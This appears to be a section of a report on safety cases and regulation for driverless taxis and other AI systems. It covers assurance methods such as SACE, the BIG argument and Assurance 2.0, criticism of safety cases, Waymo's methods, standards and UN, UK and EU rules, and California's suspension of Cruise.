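AMLAS, described earlier, helps engineers build the argument for the detector. SACE, also from the University of York, does the same for the whole taxi. At each of its eight stages, the engineers produce evidence and a piece of argument for the safety case. York first issued SACE in July 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last stage.

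| Stage | What the engineers do for the taxi | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | State what the taxi does on its own, and describe the streets, weather and road users it will meet | The limits of the claim |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examine each decision the taxi makes in that setting and find those that could cause harm | A list of situations the design must handle |
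| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the taxi as a whole must behave in those situations, including restrictions after a failure | A definition of safe behaviour that doesn't depend on particular components |
| 4. Safety requirements | Break these rules down for sensing, planning and braking, and then for their parts | A link from the detector's target back to a danger on the street |
| 5. Design | Choose an architecture, including any redundancy and monitors, and have an independent person review it | Reasons to believe the design can meet the requirements |
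| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for harm the chosen parts could cause, such as a camera that works badly in low sun | Further requirements, design changes or restrictions |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Show that the taxi detects the edge of its domain and reduces the risk once it is beyond it | An argument for conditions that the rest of the case excludes |
| 8. Verification | Test, simulate or prove that the taxi meets each requirement | Evidence, with a justification of how much it covers |

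The second stage is more systematic than a brainstorm. For each decision, the engineers examine combinations of what is actually there, what the machine registers as being there, and what it could do next. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that meets an object in a corridor. If the robot hasn't detected the object and continues, it collides with it. If it has detected the object and stops to wait, they still record a possible hazard, because the robot may be blocking the way.

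Engineers who applied this to a taxi at a dark junction could therefore find the blocking hazard, even if the taxi's software worked perfectly. They might still underestimate it, because one taxi blocking a junction for a minute is a nuisance, but 240 of them can halt a city's emergency services.

The seventh stage deals with a problem that many safety arguments leave out. A car often can't measure the edge of its domain directly, so engineers have to find a substitute measurement. In one of the guide's examples, the domain excludes very heavy rain, and the car treats the fast setting of its automatic wipers as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain becomes too heavy.

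A safety case needs a separate argument for handing control to a person at the edge of the system's operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost half a kilometre in that time.

### What SACE leaves out

SACE covers only what engineers do before deployment. They are meant to plan for operation and maintenance, but the guide doesn't cover the safety work done once the taxis are in service.

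SACE also focuses on a single autonomous system. The engineers consider how the taxi interacts with others, including other machines like it, but SACE does not explicitly cover the extra problems that arise when several autonomous machines collaborate. It therefore offers little help with sub-claim C, which depends on how many taxis share the same remote workers.

SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. The UK's Law Commission asked the public to choose between a car as safe as a competent and careful driver, one as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, and one safer than the average driver. None won a majority. On the same evidence, the taxi could pass under one definition and fail under another.

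Even within its scope, the method can't guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can describe every scenario on an urban street, so they require a separate argument that the list is good enough. Reviews, simulations and data from machines in service can support that argument, but a team can complete all eight stages and still overlook the power cut.

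### Adding the people who bear the risk

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument includes the meaning of "safe enough" in the safety case. It has four parts. In the ethical part, engineers weigh safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explain why the people affected should accept the result. The system part builds on SACE. The third part, which builds on AMLAS, covers single-purpose models, such as the pedestrian detector. The fourth covers general-purpose models, such as the one that takes passengers' spoken requests.

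Habli and colleagues want these parts to inform one another. One of their examples is a trained system that recommends treatments for sepsis. Recommending a drug that raises blood pressure would be dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model for such recommendations during training, so the hazard doctors identify and the engineers' training decision belong in the same argument.

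Suppose the taxi's detector misses wheelchair users five times as often as other pedestrians. Few pedestrians use wheelchairs, so the taxi might still meet its overall collision target, and a safety case built only on that target would pass. With a BIG argument, the company would have to either fix the detector or explain, in the ethical part, why wheelchair users should accept the extra risk.

This gives the dispute a place in the case but doesn't settle it. Two companies could use the same structure and reach opposite conclusions about how much risk is fair. Since the system part builds on SACE, engineers would also have to extend it themselves to cover a fleet.

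### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable AI models have also adopted the term "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has published safety case sketches and templates.

One such template is for an inability argument. A developer might claim that a model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, and cite its failure on a set of test tasks as evidence. The argument depends on how good the tests are, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have led to success. Once a model can do the tasks, the developer needs a different argument, for example that safeguards prevent misuse.

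Feakins and colleagues object that this work concentrates on deployment. They compare AI development with aviation, where an engine is safe to use because of careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. Testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong is likewise only one step. They want developers to start earlier, for example by changing how they train a model to limit its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

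They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One template links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no reasoning to show why the evidence is enough. All three work at York, where Habli helped to develop the methods they recommend, so they aren't neutral. But their criticism of the missing reasoning is fair, because the invented objection about the power cut applied at that same point.

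*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why the aviation model may not transfer. Traditional cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of general-purpose models discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't justify each behaviour by pointing to a design decision. Better records of the development process would help, but a safety case for such a model will probably have to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an aircraft engine does.

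Many tasks also have no agreed right answer, so engineers argue that the AI is no worse than the process it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that often nobody formally certified that process either, so the comparison may only show that the new system is as good as something of unknown quality.

An update can also leave the safety case describing software that the car no longer uses. If the taxi company rents its language model from a supplier, the supplier may change the model without notice. Lee and colleagues propose templates for revising a safety case after an update, and apply their approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate bids for contracts. Their example shows that people can write such a case, but not that it leads to better decisions.

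### Can a safety case mislead its own authors?

Nancy Leveson, who helped to develop STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias, and a company that has spent years on a product has a strong incentive to believe it is safe. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

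The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, supports her point. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had treated it largely as paperwork. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and they missed the fire hazard that destroyed it.

Feakins and colleagues call such documents "paper safety". They report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development. That may be true of an ideal safety case, but the Nimrod safety case came from an industry that had long experience with them.

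One disaster doesn't show whether safety cases do more good than harm. To test this directly, researchers could give several engineering teams the same taxi design with ten hidden faults, have half the teams write a safety case, and count the faults each group finds. Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, acknowledge critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective. They say that industries adopt the approach because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

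### How sure should anyone be of the top claim?

Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence a safety case justifies. If the engineers are 95% sure of each of the taxi's three sub-claims, and certain that the three together imply the top claim, their doubts add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure of the top claim.

The figure depends heavily on how they divide the argument. Suppose they split sub-claim A into separate claims about pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and again write 95% beside each. With five claims, the doubt rises to 25%, even though the taxi hasn't changed. A consistent assessor who was 95% sure of A would be at least that sure of each part, and usually surer. But these numbers are mostly personal judgements, and few people can reliably distinguish 95% from 98%.

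Averaging has the opposite weakness. If the engineers are 99% sure of nine claims and have no reason to believe a tenth, such as that the brakes work, their average confidence is still 89%.

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed many proposed methods of this kind in 2017. They found that the methods can produce implausible results, and that their inventors usually supported them with worked examples rather than controlled experiments or historical studies. A precise confidence figure for the taxi's whole safety case would therefore deserve less trust than the detector's error rate, which comes from counting errors.

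### Putting the objections into the case

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 partly in response to such criticism. Engineers record each serious doubt in the safety case as a "defeater", next to the step it could undermine. They must then refute the doubt with further argument and evidence, change the case, or state that they accept the remaining risk. In the taxi's safety case, "all the requests came on ordinary days" would be a defeater for the step from the logs to sub-claim C.

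Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose a help centre able to cope with a citywide power cut would produce the company's good logs 95% of the time. A centre unable to cope would produce them just as often on ordinary days, so the logs don't help engineers tell which kind of centre they have. But suppose a centre able to cope would pass a test with 1,000 requests in an hour 95% of the time, and one unable to cope would pass only 5% of the time. Passing is then 19 times as likely if the claim is true, and engineers who were 50% sure of the claim before the test could be 95% sure after a pass.

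This addresses confirmation bias more directly than more favourable results would, but it covers a problem like the power cut only if someone thinks of it first. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is that no realistic new information should overturn the conclusion, which is hard to meet on an open street.

A related proposal is to have a separate team write a "risk case" against deployment, which the decision-maker can compare with the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence and others considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that an opposing team would find fewer faults, and an experiment could settle that question too.

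### Waymo's credibility assessment

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that safety cases naturally tend towards confirmation bias and selective reporting, and describes how Waymo tries to deal with this. Waymo worked out how it would judge the credibility of its case before writing the formal case, and published the approach so that others could criticise it.

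Assessors review a safety case in three parts. First, they work down from the top claim and check whether the targets are reasonable and together support that claim. Second, they work up from the evidence and check how rigorous it is and whether it covers enough situations. Third, they check that the company follows its procedures in practice and updates the case when it learns something new.

Waymo sets targets both for rates across the fleet and for behaviour in single events, because a good average can hide bad behaviour in a particular scenario. Its safety case also covers its whole ride service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance. Favarò and colleagues argue that when a company runs a fleet, only an assessment of the service can be thorough. This scope is wider than SACE's, although most of their examples still concern how a car drives.

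*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues) adds a scoring scheme for the evidence. For each claim, assessors score whether the company has specified a suitable process and whether it has carried that process out. They score the state of the evidence separately. Schnelle and colleagues describe the scheme as a starting point that isn't conclusive on its own, and its main use is to guide improvements inside the company.

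A claim can be false even when its scores are high. For example, a company can write a good procedure for answering its taxis' requests and follow it every time, but the procedure may still be wrong for a fleet ten times as large. Favarò and colleagues also describe their paper as covering methods, not results, so outsiders can use it to judge Waymo's approach but not whether the evidence meets the targets.

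### Keeping the case true after launch

The claims in a safety case can become false once the taxis are in service. Engineers can use safety performance indicators to check whether a claim still holds. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a target value. For sub-claim C, the indicator might be the share of requests that remote workers answer within two minutes, with a target of 99%.

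Waymo already does such monitoring. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company checks after each deployment whether the cars meet the metrics on which it based its approval. Favarò and colleagues add that more driving makes the safety estimates more certain, but that high confidence in measures of actual harm will take years.

An indicator can also change too late to prevent harm. In the invented fleet, workers normally answer 300 requests an hour, 99.8% of them quickly. If a two-hour power cut led to 1,200 slow answers, the day's share of quick answers would fall to about 84% and trigger an investigation, but the taxis would already have blocked the ambulances. The number of taxis per remote worker would be a better indicator for this hazard because it changes as the fleet grows, well before anything goes wrong.

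Companies also widen a taxi's domain in stages. Suppose a new taxi is much worse than expected and averages one collision every 100,000 km. If the company starts with 10 taxis that each drive 300 km a day, it should expect about one collision in the first month. With 300 taxis, it should expect about 27. The small trial can't prove that the taxi meets its target, but it limits the number of people who get hurt if it doesn't.

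Waymo also widens deployment in stages. *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes how the company reassesses risk and readiness when it starts driving in a new city or adds a new type of vehicle. Favarò and colleagues list the planned fleet size among the things each review has to consider, and explain that missing a target delays approval.

Small trials are least informative about problems that depend on size. In a citywide power cut, 10 of the invented taxis would make at most 100 requests an hour, well below the 600 the centre can handle. The backlog in San Francisco in December 2025 shows that Waymo's reviews didn't prevent every such problem, but nobody outside the company knows how many others they caught.

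### Guarantees that machines exchange as they meet

The methods above depend on people to revise the case. In dynamic assurance, machines would do part of this work while they operate. Kabir and Papadopoulos argue in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* that no single authority controls a city's connected vehicles and traffic equipment, and that these can be arranged in too many ways for anyone to analyse beforehand. Each machine would therefore carry a model of its own dependability, covering its possible faults, what it can guarantee and what it needs from other machines. When machines meet, monitoring software would exchange this information and work out whether they can operate together safely.

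For example, a junction with its own cameras might guarantee to report every pedestrian on the crossing as long as visibility is above 100 metres. An approaching taxi might guarantee that it can cross at 50 km/h if it receives these reports and at 20 km/h if it doesn't. When fog forms, the junction withdraws its guarantee and the taxi slows down. This is the assume-guarantee reasoning described earlier, except that machines check the assumptions during operation instead of engineers checking them beforehand.

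Kabir and Papadopoulos have only demonstrated the idea. In their example, three robots in a factory cell have to drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do all three jobs but only one at a time, and it may lose some of its abilities if a tool breaks. A probabilistic model combines the robots' reports to determine whether the cell can continue as it is, needs to swap jobs between robots, or has to stop. The model gave the expected answer in all six hypothetical scenarios they report. For instance, when two of the robots could only tighten screws, the result was that no arrangement would work.

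The example is much easier than the problem it is meant to illustrate. With eight possible states for each robot and six ways to assign the jobs, there are only 3,072 combinations, and a computer could check them all before the factory opened. The model covers whether the cell can finish its work, which Kabir and Papadopoulos treat as the safety requirement, but not whether a robot might injure someone.

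In a city, the taxi's monitor would have to handle arrangements that nobody had listed, and its model would have to include the hazards. It would also have to rely on reports from a rival company's cars. Kabir and Papadopoulos identify limited knowledge of how far a machine can trust other parties' information as a source of uncertainty.

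## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

Officials already have to decide whether driverless taxis may carry passengers. They draw on regulations, which are law, and on standards, which are voluntary documents that experts agree on. A company that follows a recognised standard can often use that as evidence that its product meets the law.

Countries differ in who checks vehicles. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which don't explicitly cover driverless systems, and that each state decides whether driverless cars may operate. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it is sold. Within the US, the aviation regulator usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system and the road regulator near the end, according to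 the National Academies.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise in cars when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a man in a long robe. Engineers search for "triggering conditions", like the robe, and test how the car responds to them. To address conditions they haven't thought of, they drive, simulate and analyse until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company has to set the acceptable level of risk and justify it.

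ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to the trained component itself. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the first standards to require an assurance argument for AI, the paper's term for a safety case. The paper suggests checking such an argument in service by counting the consecutive images in which the detector misses a person, and investigating if the count passes, for example, five. This would catch clustered misses, which a recall figure hides. But a taxi on the road has no hand-drawn labels, so only another sensor or a later detection of the same person could reveal a miss.

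ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of the whole automated vehicle. UL 4600, a US standard now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and interactions with people, but sets no pass mark for performance on the road. A company could use UL 4600 to consider what happens if 300 taxis call the help centre at once, but neither document provides a method for predicting how a fleet will affect a city.

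### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations approved two texts that UN News calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that governments can write into their own law, and Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years (*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 lets participating countries recognise one another's approvals.

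Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it could take effect around the end of January 2027.

Both texts make the manufacturer produce most of the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists simulation, track and road tests, a safety case, and reports on how the cars perform after launch. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures its staff use to find and deal with hazards for as long as the cars are in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on the safety case instead of a single performance figure. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also supplement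 tests with the manufacturer's documents because the systems are so complex.

Officials can also run their own tests. Proposed guidance for the UN regulation, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says an assessor may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and may test the car inside its design domain, at the edge or beyond it. If the taxi company claims that its cars stop safely in fog, the assessor can simulate fog. This is a good way to check the company's claims, but an assessor who starts from the safety case could easily miss a hazard that the company missed, such as the citywide power cut.

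These rules are only beginning to cover fleets. On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the next phase include an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A week later, the US road regulator submitted a list of possible chapters for its own guidance, including remote assistance and encounters with emergency crews, both of which mattered in San Francisco (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

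### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The statement must aim for authorised automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer with them than without them. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft statement, treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard than the average driver.

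The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Officials will now analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* from techUK, a trade association that supports the draft. The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers.

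The draft's ten principles include that a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and stay within the limits of its design. One principle would forbid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so it could apply to the detector described earlier that often misses wheelchair users. Another would require vehicles to respond safely to instructions from emergency services. The minister would consider these principles before authorising a vehicle and in an annual review of the performance of all self-driving vehicles on the road.

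In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that the draft doesn't expressly address cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring, and that being "considerate" around vulnerable people sounds weaker than driving carefully and competently. The department says other parts of the framework will cover hacking and monitoring.

### Why a human standard is hard to test

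The department decided against a numerical test, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, partly because British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time. A pilot with 50 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would cover 3.65 million km in a year, less than a third of the 11.5 million km that this report's example target requires. Collision counts are also available too late to help decide whether to let the cars start driving.

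The comparison group is also a problem. The draft says that any data on human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, but nobody has a crash rate for such drivers.

The department therefore proposes to test behaviour. People in six public workshops likewise described careful and competent driving by what drivers do rather than by statistics. The British driving-test agency has already adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

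A driving test works for people because examiners can take a great deal for granted, such as that someone who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly recognise the next, whatever she is wearing. Assessors can't assume this of a trained detector, so the test would have to be much longer. If an assessor sends 100 pedestrians into the taxi's path at random and it stops for all of them, the 3/n rule implies that it might still fail in up to 3% of such encounters. With one dangerous encounter every ten hours, as in the earlier example, a 3% failure rate would mean a collision about every 330 hours. The National Academies like the idea of a driving test but warn that test tracks alone can never cover enough conditions, so engineers also need accurate simulations of the car and its surroundings.

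Another approach is to define a reference driver and require the car to do at least as well. Suppose the reference driver takes a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 50 km/h, this driver needs about 28 metres to stop, and the taxi, which reacts in half a second, needs 21. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 12 metres ahead, the taxi would hit her but still pass, because the reference driver would hit her too. A careful driver would have seen the parked cars and slowed to about 28 km/h beforehand. The comparison tests braking but not this kind of caution, which is harder to put into a formula.

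The UN regulation has the same difficulty, since it requires safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase, whether by reference driver, by behaviour or in some other way (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). This is practical, but two manufacturers could then meet the standard in ways that nobody can compare.

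The last step in the department's reasoning is the most doubtful. It infers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles "collectively will be equivalent to careful and competent". San Francisco's power cut is a counterexample. Asking for confirmation before crossing a dark junction is careful behaviour for a single taxi, but more than 1,500 taxis stalled that day. The annual review of the fleet might detect such a problem, but only after it had happened.

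Cities may look more directly than national regulators at how driverless services affect traffic. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses congestion and encounters with emergency services among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services. In its reply to the committee, techUK objects that local consent works best when it follows the national framework. But that framework concentrates on the vehicle, so a city that assessed only what the framework covers would learn little about its own traffic.

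### Aircraft and nuclear sites

Aviation and nuclear regulators start from stricter targets and allow fewer uses of AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts uses of AI into three levels. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person as a team, and at Level 3 it acts largely on its own, as a driverless taxi does. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, as does the formal proposal on trustworthy AI that it opened for consultation in November 2025.

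EASA's guidance calls for much the same evidence about the AI component as AMLAS does: a defined operating domain, data that represent it, and proof that performance holds on data the model hasn't seen. The model must not keep learning in service. Developers also have to assess, for the aircraft as a whole, how the AI could contribute to a failure and whether the crew can understand its output and override it. EASA therefore looks most closely at the interaction between the AI and its user. The assessment is easier when a pilot can override the AI, but the experiments on people working with AI suggest that regulators should test this fallback rather than assume it works.

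Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a safety consultancy. The study is advice to the regulator, not a rule. It recommends that analysts examine the whole system, including the people who run it, before they focus on the AI component. It recommends this order because engineers can't fully specify the component's behaviour or follow its reasoning, which limits what testing can achieve. If the rest of the plant can tolerate the AI's errors, the regulator may not need strong evidence about the AI.

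This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position, but Bloomfield co-founded Adelard, so their agreement isn't independent support. Adelard also thinks that assuring a model that keeps learning in operation is likely to be infeasible in most cases, because someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. It suggests that design and maintenance are easier places to start, since engineers may be able to check the AI's output before anyone relies on it, which a taxi's passengers can't do.

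### General rules for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report with no binding requirements, gives advice on AI in safety functions across industries. It sorts AI into three classes: AI that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that requires additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist. A small decision tree that engineers can read might belong in the first class, while a pedestrian detector needs at least additional methods. The National Academies describe the planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a draft in 2025 and expect it to set requirements that standards for cars, machinery and process plants can build on. Both documents cover a safety function in a product, not a group of products that interact in use.

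The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow human oversight, and make their systems suitably accurate and robust. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as managing road traffic or the electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

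These duties mostly do not apply directly to driverless taxis and aircraft, because separate EU laws govern their approval. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act's high-risk duties could therefore apply to a trained model that controls the city's traffic lights but not to the city's driverless taxis.

Locherer and colleagues describe how assessment would work for a trained safety component in factory machinery under the AI Act as first passed and the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. An independent organisation, called a notified body, examines a sample of the product, each individual unit, or the manufacturer's quality system. It can inspect the training data and the model, and request more evidence. But Locherer and colleagues report that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic method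 for judging such components, although they have one for conventional software.

The Act requires high-risk AI to withstand errors that arise from its interactions with people and other systems. Monitoring after launch must also cover its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. These duties fall on each product's provider. If the traffic lights and the taxis each work as approved but together jam the city, two companies may each have to report a problem, but no one has to assess beforehand how the two systems will affect the city together.

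### California's approval of Cruise

A regulator may approve a complex system with little evidence about how it performs as a whole. On 10 August 2023, for example, California's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The companies had submitted passenger safety plans and data on their trips. City officials opposed the decision and cited dozens of cases in which driverless cars had got in the way of fire crews. One commissioner who voted in favour acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to judge the cars against human drivers.

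On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It ruled that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Part of the dispute was whether Cruise had shown officials the full video of the crash.

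Pulling over is a standard fallback and would have been right in most collisions. Here the software misjudged the type of collision, so a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk caused further injury. Fleet-wide averages would not have revealed this in advance. The regulators had approved the service on records of ordinary operation, and they suspended it largely because of this one event and the company's account of it.

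### Wait, or gather evidence under supervision?

The National Academies find that current guidance can't meet the stringent requirements of safety-critical systems. They want regulators to make manufacturers show that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. They also recommend review boards, like those that approve medical experiments on people, to check that a company has analysed the risks and put suitable safety measures in place.

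Bystanders may also have weaker legal protection while self-driving cars are being trialled. Uber and the AI company Wayve began offering self-driving rides in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver at the wheel. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) argues that the law requiring insurers to pay without proof of negligence may not apply while a person has to monitor the car. An injured cyclist might then have to prove who was at fault.

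Waiting, however, doesn't produce the missing evidence. Nobody can learn in a laboratory how London's pedestrians will treat a driverless taxi, or whether a simulator represents them accurately. If the cars are safer than human drivers, delay also means more deaths, and the Department for Transport gives this as a reason not to set a stricter standard. techUK argues that responsible early services will help to demonstrate safety. Its members would profit from these services, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

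A supervised trial is well suited to finding faults in a single taxi, because the safety driver can intervene before a fault hurts anyone. Engineers then have to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, and passing the trial shows only that the taxis are safe with safety drivers on board. A small trial is nearly useless for studying overload and gridlock unless the company deliberately creates those conditions, for example in a drill with the fire service.

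The case for waiting is therefore strongest for large driverless fleets. Trials are easiest to justify when the regulator decides in advance what evidence each stage must produce and which results would end it. The National Academies' proposals allow for such trials, since they also support supervised test environments (regulatory sandboxes) and an independent body to collect reports of crashes and near misses.

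| Instrument | Component | Single system | Interacting systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Weaknesses that could trigger a hazard | Tests of known hazards and a search for unknown ones | Other road users, as seen from one car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data, test results and an assurance argument | Requirements traced down from the car | Little |
| ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 | Support for claims about the vehicle | Tests and a safety case | People and surroundings, but no method for fleets |
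| UN Regulation No. 185 | No separate pass mark | Safety case, management system, tests and monitoring | Reports from service; a fleet recovery plan is only a proposal |
| UK Act and draft Statement | Nothing separate | Behaviour of a careful and competent driver | Emergency services; yearly review of all self-driving vehicles |
| EASA guidance and proposal | Representative data and performance on new data | Safety assessment of the aircraft function | Mainly the AI and its user |
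| Adelard's advice on nuclear sites | A fixed model, with limited trust in tests | The whole system first, including its tolerance of AI errors | Operators and their organisation |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Whether adequate assessment methods exist | The safety function the AI serves | Little |
| EU AI Act | Data quality, accuracy and robustness | Risk management, records and human oversight | Monitoring by each provider, where relevant |
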